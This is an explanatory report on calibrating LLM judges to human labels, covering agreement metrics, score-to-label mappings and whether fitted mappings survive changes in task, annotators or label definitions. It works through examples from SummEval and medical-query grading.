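# Does an LLM judge aligned to human labels stay aligned on new tasks, annotators and label definitions?

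## What an LLM judge is and what it means to align one

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that people prompt or train to evaluate text, usually text written by another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main formats. In single-answer grading, the judge reads one answer and returns a score, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either prompt can include a reference answer, which helps when a question has a right answer. In a small test on maths questions, GPT-4 judged wrong answers to be correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had already worked out on its own. Other judges return categories, such as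 "toxic" or "not toxic".

LLM judges do work that people would otherwise do. Qualities like helpfulness or coherence have no answer key, and older automatic measures, which count words shared with a reference text, track human opinion poorly. Human raters are slow and expensive. In 2023, rating 1,600 summaries with ChatGPT cost about $3.20, and *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) estimated that human evaluation cost 10 to 20 times as much. Judges are now also used outside language model research. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes their use in health settings, where models score responses against criteria that experts wrote.

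An LLM judge's labels are useful only if they resemble the labels people would have given, and often they don't. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) studied three models that graded translations from 0 to 6. The models used mostly the top of the scale, while human raters spread their grades out. When the task was rating the fluency of summaries, the models' labels matched the human ones less than 5% of the time.

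In this report, aligning a judge means bringing its labels closer to those of a chosen group of people. (In AI safety, the word has a broader meaning that concerns a system's goals.) A developer can rewrite the judge's prompt, train the model further on human labels, or leave the model unchanged and fit a mapping, which is a rule that converts the judge's scores into predicted human labels. The raw judge's scores are its scores before any mapping is fitted.

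### From a prompt to a score

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings for 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people hired online for small paid tasks) rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In one article, a Queen's guard slips on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist films him. A summary of this article opens with the tourist recording the scene and continues "he lost his footing and slid sideways", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell.

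*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt to have an LLM judge rate a summary for coherence. The prompt begins with the instruction "Your task is to rate the summary on one metric" and defines coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences". It then lists steps that the model itself wrote beforehand: read the article, compare the summary with it, and assign a score. The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form with the word "Coherence:" for the model to complete.

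The model could simply answer with a digit. Liu and colleagues found that whole digits bunch together, often at 3, and leave many summaries tied. They therefore weighted each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

GPT-4 did not output those probabilities at the time, so they ran the prompt 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. In a hypothetical example, if 20 runs return a 2 three times, a 3 nine times, a 4 seven times and a 5 once, the judge's score is the average, 3.3.

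The three experts gave the guard summary an average of 2.7 for coherence, so their whole-number ratings must add up to 8. A judge score of 3.3 is about 0.6 above that average. But if the experts' ratings were 2, 3 and 3, the judge's score rounded to 3 matches two of them exactly. Whether the judge did well, on this item or over a whole dataset, depends on how one compares its scores with the experts' ratings.

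### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, or exact agreement, is the share of items on which the judge's label and the human label coincide. Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_i-m_x}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-m_y}{s_y}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the judge's score and the human score for item $i$. Over all $n$ items, $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the average scores, and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations, which measure spread. The value of $r$ ranges from −1 to 1. The formula subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's spread, so adding two points to every score leaves $r$ unchanged. A rank correlation uses only the order of the items. Spearman's version, $\rho$, applies Pearson's formula to the ranks.

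Accuracy can look good for a bad reason. If people label 90 of 100 answers acceptable, a judge that calls all 100 acceptable is 90% accurate and has distinguished nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their label frequencies but assigned labels independently. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0. On ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes a one-level disagreement less than a three-level one.

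Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows missing ratings. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. In this literature, it mainly measures how consistent the human raters are with each other. In SummEval, it was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts. The experts then reviewed their sharpest disagreements while seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. So a high alpha partly reflects how the ratings were collected.

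The measures can give very different results. In a small example, four summaries have human labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge A scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Judge B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 1.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 75% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Cohen's kappa, weighted by squared distance | 0.71 | 0.10 |
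| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.71 | 0.11 |

Judge A ranks the summaries perfectly but gets every score wrong. Subtracting one point from each score makes it match the human labels. Judge B scores three of the four summaries correctly, but its scores have almost no correlation with the human labels because its one mistake gives the best summary the same score as the worst. No similar adjustment helps B, because a rule that uses only the score must give those two summaries the same label. Roughly, a mapping from scores to labels can correct how a judge uses the scale, but it can't separate items that the judge scored the same.

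Real judges often have both faults. The two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had Pearson correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings, and their scores were 23 and 10 points too high on average. Stronger judges can pass a correlation test and still fail one based on kappa. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with three human annotators on 1,994 answers to questions with known solutions. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of them also had a kappa within or above the range of the humans' agreement with each other.

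A judge's agreement with the same labels can look quite different depending on the metric. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level score matched the human label exactly on 66.7% of items, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, so most of its misses must have been small. Correlation also depends on which items are in the sample. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Rank correlations with human scores were 0.78 to 0.87 on pairs that did not match and only 0.23 to 0.41 on pairs that did. The paper notes that people scored every matching pair high, and when human scores barely vary, a judge has little order to reproduce.

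Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) observe in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that none of these measures has an accepted threshold for replacing human raters. Researchers usually compare the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. Zheng and colleagues reported that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairwise votes, while two humans agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures for the first question of each conversation were 66% and 63%.

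### Calibration and the Brier score

Some judges return a probability, such as 0.8 that an answer is acceptable. A developer can use this to accept high-scoring answers automatically and send the rest to a person. The judge should then be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are acceptable, and likewise for every other probability.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

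$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Take five summaries, of which human raters accept the first two. The mapped column shows what a fitted mapping might return.

| Summary | Human label | Raw probability | Squared error | Mapped probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
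| 3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.7225 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.6400 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The raw judge orders the summaries correctly, with both acceptable ones above the other three. But its probabilities average 0.85, which is far too high because people accepted 40% of the summaries. A judge that always answered 0.4 would have a better Brier score, 0.24, and would be perfectly calibrated on these five items. It would not distinguish acceptable summaries from unacceptable ones, so calibration alone is not enough. The mapping keeps the raw judge's order and lowers the Brier score to 0.04.

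Afrin and Shihab (2026) state in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that converting a judge's scores to probabilities can't change how well it ranks on any dataset, as long as higher scores always become higher probabilities. A judge that ranks well can therefore have excellent or terrible calibration, so checking its ranking on new data does not show whether its probabilities are still calibrated. Their experiments used correctness under fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, rather than human ratings, but the same argument applies to human labels.

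### What may change after the fitting

The early validations, from 2023, mostly tested judges on one or a few benchmarks, such as Zheng and colleagues' chatbot questions or SummEval. On SummEval, Liu and colleagues reported an average Spearman correlation of 0.514. In 2024, in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and found that agreement varied widely. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from 0.84 on one instruction-following dataset to −0.24 on a conversation-safety dataset. Bavaresco and colleagues advised checking judges against human labels for each task.

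That advice is expensive to follow, so it is tempting to align a judge once and use it everywhere. The source is the labelled dataset used to align the judge, and the target is the new setting. The source contains one task, one pool of annotators and one set of label definitions, and any of the three may differ in the target.

The task changes, for example, when a judge aligned on news summaries is used to score customer emails. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), one judge's rank correlation with the average of three raters was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for making up acronyms. The raters also agreed less with each other on the last two tasks, and the paper attributes the drop to those tasks being more subjective.

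The annotators change when different people rate the same items. The five crowdworkers gave the guard summary 3.2 for coherence and 3.4 for consistency, while the experts gave it 2.7 and 2.0. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all 1,600 summaries with a single judge. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

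The label definition changes when someone alters the criterion, the scale or the instructions so that a "4" means something different. The same experts rated the guard summary 2.7 for coherence and 4.7 for fluency. A correction that is right for one criterion could easily be wrong for the other.

These results are mostly for raw judges. They show that agreement changes, but not whether a fitted correction would still work after the change. The five summaries in the table show how a correction could fail. Suppose more lenient annotators accept the first four. The judge's scores are the same as before and still rank the summaries perfectly, but the Brier score is now 0.13 for the raw scores and 0.24 for the mapped ones. The mapping that improved the judge's scores for the first group of annotators makes them worse for the second, and the scores alone would not reveal this. Whether an alignment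 can be reused depends on how often this happens in practice, which kinds of change cause it, and how many new human labels it takes to detect.

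## Fitting a mapping from judge scores to human labels

A mapping can be as simple as a lookup table that lists the label to report for each label the judge might give. Van den Burg and colleagues build such a table from about 100 items that have both a judge label and a human label. They need nothing from the judge but its answers, so the method works with closed commercial models. They present the table as a linear mapping, which looks more general but reduces to a lookup table.

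### How the linear mapping works

The judge gives each of $N$ items one of $m$ labels, and the human raters give each item one of $n$ labels. The two sets of labels may differ. For instance, the judge could give one to five stars while people answer "bad", "average" or "good". The method turns each label into a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen label, so "average" becomes (0, 1, 0). Stacking these vectors as rows gives an $N \times m$ matrix $Z$ for the judge and an $N \times n$ matrix $Y$ for the humans.

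The method then looks for the matrix $W$ that best turns $Z$ into $Y$:

$$\min_W \; \|ZW - Y\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term adds up the squared differences between the predictions and the human labels. The second penalizes large entries in $W$. Van den Burg and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.000001, just enough to keep the calculation from breaking down when a judge label never occurs. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

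$$W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

For a new item, the method takes the row of $W$ for the judge's label and outputs the human label with the largest entry in that row (the argmax).

Because every row of $Z$ contains a single 1, one can write the solution out by hand. No item has two judge labels, so $Z^\top Z$ is zero except on its diagonal, where the entry for judge label $z$ is $n_z$, the number of items that received it. The entry of $Z^\top Y$ for judge label $z$ and human label $y$ is $n_{zy}$, the number of items that received both. Inverting a diagonal matrix means dividing by each diagonal entry, so

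$$W_{zy} = \frac{n_{zy}}{n_z + \lambda}$$

Apart from the tiny $\lambda$, this is the share of items with judge label $z$ that people labeled $y$. Every entry in a row has the same denominator, so the largest entry has the largest count. The method therefore replaces each judge label with the most common human label among the fitting items with that judge label.

The mapping does not use the order of the labels. Suppose a judge gave ten items a 3, and people rated four of them 1, three 4 and three 5. The mapping turns every 3 into a 1, although people rated six of the ten items 4 or 5.

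The mapping chooses the best human label for each judge label separately, so no other rule based only on the judge's label can match more human labels on the fitting items. On those items, it is therefore at least as accurate as using the judge's original labels or giving every item the most common human label. On new items it can be less accurate than either, because spreading 100 items over five or seven labels leaves some of the counts very small.

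### Results on 29 tasks

Van den Burg and colleagues tested three judges: Claude-3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-3 70B. Of the 29 tasks, 28 came with their prompts from JUDGE-BENCH, the collection by Bavaresco and colleagues. For each task they fitted a separate mapping on 100 random items and tested it on 300 others, or split smaller datasets 25 to 75. They repeated this ten times with different splits. (They also tried one fitted mapping on three related tasks.)

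The main result is a 142% average improvement in agreement, measured as accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the mapping for six tasks, and the average over all 29.

| Task | Claude-3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: fluency | 4.5 → 79.7 | 3.3 → 79.7 | 2.6 → 80.2 |
| Medical safety: response type | 5.6 → 79.9 | 11.0 → 68.1 | 5.6 → 75.1 |
| Medical safety: query risk level | 39.7 → 85.0 | 43.2 → 85.3 | 21.1 → 85.2 |
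| Reasoning about stories: contradiction | 68.6 → 78.0 | 57.2 → 77.9 | 61.6 → 78.0 |
| News summaries (Newsroom): fluency | 28.0 → 25.9 | 20.3 → 24.0 | 30.7 → 29.8 |
| Instruction following (LLMBar) | 85.1 → 85.1 | 77.2 → 77.2 | 86.5 → 86.5 |
| Average of 29 tasks | 52.1 → 62.5 | 38.3 → 58.7 | 51.1 → 62.9 |

The average accuracy over all judges and tasks rose from 47% to 61%, a relative gain of 30%. The 142% figure is higher because it averages the relative gains of individual tasks. A task that starts at 50% can at most double, but Llama's accuracy on SummEval fluency started at 2.6% and rose by about 3,000%. That task and medical response type account for about 115 of the 142 percentage points. Over the other 27 tasks, the mean relative gain is about 28%, and much of that comes from Mixtral, the weakest of the raw judges. For Claude, the median gain over all 29 tasks is 7%.

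The mapping still raised accuracy on 23 of the 29 tasks for Claude, 24 for Mixtral and 21 for Llama. On LLMBar, the fitted table changed no labels. With only 20 fitting items, the two largest gains stayed almost the same, but some smaller ones became losses. Llama's accuracy on the coherence of SummEval summaries fell from 40.9% to 35.7%.

Van den Burg and colleagues also report that on four of the six tasks with several annotators, the aligned judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. However, a judge can sometimes achieve this by giving every item the same label. If raters independently choose "average" half the time, "good" 30% of the time and "bad" 20% of the time, two of them agree on 38% of items ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$), while a judge that always answers "average" agrees with each of them on 50%.

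### How much of the gain is the majority label?

If a mapping always gives the same label, its accuracy depends only on how often people give that label. So if three very different judges have the same accuracy after mapping, their mappings may not depend on the judges' scores. On SummEval fluency, the three mapped accuracies are within about half a percentage point of each other, and with 20 fitting items they are all between 77% and 78%. Three constant mappings would produce this result if about 80% of the human fluency labels were identical, but Van den Burg and colleagues do not report how often each label occurs.

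The medical tasks use data from *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022), which collected questions from a medical forum on Reddit and replies from two chatbots and from Reddit users. A nurse graded the seriousness of each question and the type of each reply. In the test sets for the paper's classifier, 607 of the 697 questions that the nurse considered medical (87%) were "non-serious". All three of van den Burg and colleagues' mappings reached about 85% on query risk level, so they probably labelled almost every question "non-serious".

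A mapping like that has high accuracy but is useless for finding emergencies. Abercrombie and Rieser had the same problem with a classifier they trained on the nurse's labels. It was right about the seriousness of 87% of all their queries, including non-medical ones, but it never predicted "serious" or "critical". One question it labelled "non-serious" came from someone who felt about to faint.

The gain on response type looks different. The three mapped accuracies range from 68% to 80%, so at least two of the mappings must have used the judge's labels. The most common reply type also made up only about half of the gradable replies in Abercrombie and Rieser's test sets, so a constant answer would probably have scored far below 68%. The raw judges scored 6% to 11%, worse than random guessing among the six options. Apparently they grouped the replies roughly as the nurse did but gave the groups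 different names, which a lookup table can correct. Cohen's kappa would not detect this similarity, because it counts only matching names as agreement. Bavaresco and colleagues found kappas of about zero on the medical data for six judges, although they also replaced refusals and other invalid answers with random labels, which lowered the scores.

Van den Burg and colleagues explain the gain on this task with an example. The nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", and the mapping learned to convert the second label to the first. The example clearly shows how the method converts the judge's labels to the nurse's without changing how the judge assesses the text. But it doesn't quite explain the jump to 80%, because "non-serious" is a grade for the question and isn't among the six options in the response-type prompt.

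Van den Burg and colleagues conclude that alignment lets small models match much larger ones. For tasks where the mapping gives the same answer for every item, this is true but uninteresting, because a judge that labelled items at random would also match the larger models.

### An example of a mapping that fails on new data

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for transfer, which means using a fitted mapping in a new setting without refitting it. In the source setting, people label 80 answers good and 20 bad. The judge is too strict and labels only 28 of the 80 good answers "good", along with 2 of the 20 bad ones.

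| | Human: good | Human: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: "good" | 28 | 2 |
| Judge: "bad" | 52 | 18 |

The raw judge is right on 28 + 18 answers, so its accuracy is 46%. The most common human label in both rows of the table is "good", so the mapping labels every answer "good". This raises accuracy to 80% but lowers Cohen's kappa from 0.13 to 0.

In the target, 30 answers are good and 70 are bad. The judge still labels 35% of the good answers "good" and 90% of the bad ones "bad", so its raw labels get $0.35 \times 30 + 0.90 \times 70 = 73.5$% of the answers right on average. The transferred mapping labels every answer "good" and gets 30% right. Refitting it on the target would restore the judge's own labels, because people agree with most of the judge's "bad" labels there.

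The mapping had mostly learned the share of good answers in the source. The judge and the raters' standards had not changed. With this judge, fitting doesn't change the judge's labels when that share is between about 22% and 58%. Above that range the mapping labels every answer good, and below it, every answer bad.

Some of the damage comes from reporting only the largest entry in each row of $W$. The two rows have different shares of good answers, 93% and 74%, so a developer who reported these shares as probabilities would preserve the judge's distinction between the two groups. The correct shares in the target are 60% and 24%, so the probabilities would be much too high, but they would still rank the better group first.

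### What other methods can learn

Other ways of aligning a judge differ in what they adjust to fit the human labels. A method with few parameters needs few labels but can correct only simple errors.

| Method | What the human labels determine | Can it separate items with the same judge score? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A replacement for each judge label | No |
| Temperature scaling | How extreme the probabilities are | No |
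| Platt scaling | How extreme they are, and how high overall | No |
| Isotonic regression, quantile matching | A curve from scores to labels that never falls | No |
| Regression on several rubric scores | The weight of each score | Yes, if their other scores differ |
| Latent-score model with covariates | The scale, and a weight for each feature of the text | Yes, if the features differ |
| New prompt, altered hidden states or retrained weights | How the model arrives at its score | Yes |

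#### Adjusting a single score

Temperature scaling works on the numbers that a model computes for each possible label just before it turns them into probabilities. With $u_k$ as the number for label $k$, the adjusted probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

The human labels determine only the temperature $T$. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 moves them further apart. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two labels, the formula divides the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by $T$, so a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no other probability crosses it.

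Platt scaling adds an offset. If $s$ is the judge's score, or the log-odds of its probability, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

where the human labels determine $a$ and $b$. In the earlier example of five summaries, the raw probabilities were all 0.75 or higher, although people accepted only the first two. Temperature scaling can't move any of these below 0.5, and the best choice of $T$ leaves the Brier score at about 0.25. Platt scaling with $a = 4$ and $b = -8$ gives 0.98, 0.69, 0.26, 0.08 and 0.03, for a Brier score of about 0.03. The offset is what corrects a judge that is too generous overall, and it is also the part that goes wrong if the target's raters are more generous than the source's.

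Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. Quantile matching also gives such a curve, but it works from the two sets of scores as wholes. If a 4 is higher than or equal to 60% of the judge's scores, it becomes the human score at the same point in the human ranking:

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

$F_J(j)$ is the share of judge scores at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the human score at that share. In the strict judge example, 70% of the judge's labels are "bad", and the human label at 70% is "good". So quantile matching would also map every label to "good".

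*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 such correction methods on five datasets with five-point scales. Its judges included GPT-5 and Kimi K3, both much stronger than the ones van den Burg and colleagues used. Fourteen of the methods improved significantly on the raw scores. Quantile matching ranked first overall, cutting the median error by 31%, to 0.53 of a point, and raising exact matches to 55%. The median Spearman correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494, so the ranking of the items did not improve even with strong judges.

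In that comparison, using all the available labels instead of a tenth of them reduced the error of methods fitted in one go by only 4.3%. The dataset mattered far more. None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own scoring criteria and a single correction has to cover all of them. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate mapping for each criterion, which is some evidence against expecting one mapping to serve many tasks.

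#### Using several scores

A mapping needs more information than one score to improve the ranking. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use one prompt to ask the judge for several scores, such as helpfulness, accuracy, coherence and fluency. They then train a small statistical model to predict the human rating from these scores. Two summaries that both get a 4 overall can receive different predictions if the judge scores one lower on accuracy.

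On SummEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with human ratings. Isotonic regression left the correlation at 0.60, while using several scores raised it to 0.74. The root mean squared error fell from 1.46 points to 0.52 with isotonic regression and to 0.42 with several scores. So correcting the single score removed most of the error in scale, and the extra scores improved the ranking. Scores on broad criteria raised the correlation to only about 0.66, and the rest of the gain came from splitting those criteria into finer ones. For comparison, a single expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the other two experts' ratings.

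The gain was less consistent elsewhere. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the best of six statistical models raised accuracy from 78% to 86%, but four of the six did worse than the raw judge. On a set of rated conversations, accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, while the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.58 to 0.62. The method also needs more labels than a lookup table, typically 100 to 500 according to Kola and colleagues.

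The model's learned weights depend on the task. Coherence and helpfulness counted most for chatbot answers, and accuracy and coherence for summaries. Kola and colleagues see this as a strength, since the same prompt can serve both tasks while the small model adapts. However, a model fitted on chatbot answers would weight the criteria wrongly for summaries.

#### Modelling where judge and humans differ

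Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, try to describe the disagreement itself. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people's ratings reflect a hidden quality score $Z^h$, and that the judge's hidden score $Z^l$ is a distorted version of it:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

Here $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the scale. $X$ lists features of the answer, such as its length, and $\gamma$ contains a weight for each feature. A set of cutoffs $\alpha$ then turns the hidden score into ratings from 0 to $K$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

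$$P(\text{human rating} \le k) = \sigma(\alpha_{k+1} - Z^h), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

Fitting starts with the probability that the judge gives to each rating. Maia Polo and colleagues read these probabilities directly for the GPT models and estimated them from 50 repeated answers for the others. They then converted the probabilities into $Z^l$ and chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ so that $(Z^l - \gamma^\top X)/\beta$ best predicted the human ratings. With only two ratings and no features, Bridge is the same as Platt scaling with $a = 1/\beta$ and $b = -\alpha_1$. The features add corrections for particular kinds of text.

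In one dataset, GPT-4.1's weight for text length was −0.39, meaning that its hidden score for an answer one standard deviation longer than average was 0.39 lower than the human ratings implied. The correction adds that amount back. All six judges valued long answers less than people did, both on BiGGen Bench and on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On Chatbot Arena, they also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences when they looked only at Chatbot Arena's technical questions, though the sample was smaller. A correction for creativity that helps with casual questions might therefore do harm with technical ones.

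Bridge achieved most of its improvement in prediction without any features. Using 20 to 320 human labels and only the cutoffs and scale, it improved accuracy and calibration over the raw judges on both datasets. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that the feature weights describe associations rather than causes and are hard to interpret if the model omits a relevant feature.

#### Changing the judge itself

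All the methods so far adjust the judge's output after it answers. A developer can instead change the prompt, for example by adding items with their human labels. Van den Burg and colleagues tried one example per label, and average accuracy changed by less than 2% for each judge. Some individual results changed more. For example, Claude's accuracy on SummEval fluency rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, still far below the 80% that the mapping reached. Bavaresco and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from examples or reworded instructions on three difficult datasets.

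*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a conflicting result. It compares a judge that sees human-rated examples in its prompt with fine-tuned judges whose scores are adjusted by a linear correction for each criterion. The judge with examples had a correlation of 0.184 with human ratings, and the corrected judges never reached that level, however many labels the correction used. With fewer than about 40 to 80 labels, the correction made the scores worse. All of these correlations are low. Part of the disagreement may arise because van den Burg and colleagues measured exact matches, which rescaling can improve a great deal.

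Choosing a prompt's examples and wording by hand is slow. *InstaJudge*, by Jang and Silavong, presents a software library that searches for better prompts automatically. The library is intended for companies with too little data to train a judge.

Developers with access to the model's internals can learn a "soft prompt" made of numbers instead of words, shift the model's hidden states (its internal activations) as it processes a text, or fine-tune its weights on human labels. These methods can change which features of a text affect the score, so they can correct errors that no mapping can. However, they leave no fixed set of raw scores to return to. A mapping takes seconds to refit, whereas Subasic and colleagues note that a fine-tuned judge needs a new training run whenever the criteria, the subject area or the underlying model changes.

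## What must stay the same for a fitted mapping to carry over

A fitted mapping summarizes how one group of people, following one set of instructions, labelled one collection of items. To see which of these can change without spoiling the mapping, it helps to write a human label $Y$ as a random draw:

$$Y \sim P(Y \mid x, a, d)$$

Here $x$ is the item, meaning everything the judge reads, including the question and the answer. $a$ is the annotator pool, and $d$ is the label definition. For simplicity, let $Y$ be 1 if a rater accepts the item and 0 otherwise.

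The label drawn for an item is random partly because the annotators in a pool disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who each label "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and each later stands by the answer. Ambiguous items and brief lapses of attention add more variation. In a dataset where four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, departures from the consensus label varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds of labelling (0.22). The choice of annotators would probably matter more for a more subjective question.

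The judge's score $S$ depends only on the item, as long as the judge and its prompt stay the same. The best possible mapping from a score $s$ to a probability is

$$r(s) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y=1 \mid X, a, d) \,\big|\, S=s\big]$$

This is the average acceptance probability of the items that get the score $s$. It can change because people become more or less likely to accept those items, or because a different mix of items gets that score.

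A new annotator pool changes $a$ and a new label definition changes $d$, but neither changes the items or their scores. A new task replaces the items and often the definition too, because rating how helpful an email is requires different instructions from rating how coherent a summary is.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Suppose a company's staff label its chatbot's replies to customers as acceptable or not, and the company fits a mapping to these labels. Three things could differ in the target.

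Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes but people treat each item as before:

$$P_{\text{tgt}}(X) \neq P_{\text{src}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{tgt}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{src}}(Y \mid X)$$

This happens if a product recall brings in many more questions about refunds, while the same staff apply the same standards.

Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, but the items within each label are of the same kinds as before:

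$$P_{\text{tgt}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{src}}(Y), \qquad P_{\text{tgt}}(X \mid Y) = P_{\text{src}}(X \mid Y)$$

For example, the company may have picked equal numbers of good and bad replies for the source, although 90% of its everyday replies are good.

Under conditional shift, the same item has a different chance of each label:

$$P_{\text{tgt}}(Y \mid X) \neq P_{\text{src}}(Y \mid X)$$

Customers might take over the rating from the staff, or the staff might receive a new rule that every reply must state a refund date. Much of the literature calls this concept shift. (Label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, but only in a way that follows from the new label frequencies. Here, conditional shift means that people's judgments of the items have changed.)

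| Shift | Does the source mapping stay right? | Can one repair it without target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Only if the score captures everything about the item that affects the label | Yes, if the source covers the target and one can estimate the change in the mix |
| Label | No | Yes, if the judge scores good and bad items differently |
| Conditional | No | Not without some further assumption |

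### When only the mix of items changes

Covariate shift can make a fitted mapping wrong even when nobody has changed their mind about any item, because the mapping uses only the score. Suppose that among the replies scored 0.8, staff accept 90% of those about passwords and 50% of those about refunds, because the judge can't check refund amounts. If the two topics are equally common among these replies in the source, the best mapping turns 0.8 into 0.70. After the recall, 90% of the replies with this score are about refunds, and the correct value is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.54$.

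The mapping would have stayed correct if the topic had carried no information about the label beyond what the score carried. Statisticians call such a score sufficient: $P(Y \mid S) = P(Y \mid X)$. In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche (2022) proved that a mapping from scores to probabilities stays correct under every covariate shift within the range of the source if and only if the score is sufficient on the source.

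If the score is sufficient, all items with the score $s$ have the same acceptance probability, so changing their mix doesn't change the acceptance rate at that score. Conversely, suppose the mapping stays right under every covariate shift. Restricting the target to the source's refund replies is a covariate shift, so refund replies scored 0.8 must have the same acceptance rate as all replies scored 0.8. The same argument works for any other group of items, so no feature of an item can help predict acceptance once the score is known.

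A judge that outputs only "good" or "bad" could meet this demanding condition only if every item had one of two acceptance probabilities. Without the condition, the fitted mapping may still happen to carry over to a particular target.

Real scores can also leave out information about quality that the judge has computed. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges' fluency scores had negative agreement with expert ratings, but small models trained on the judges' internal activations reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60 on the same criterion.

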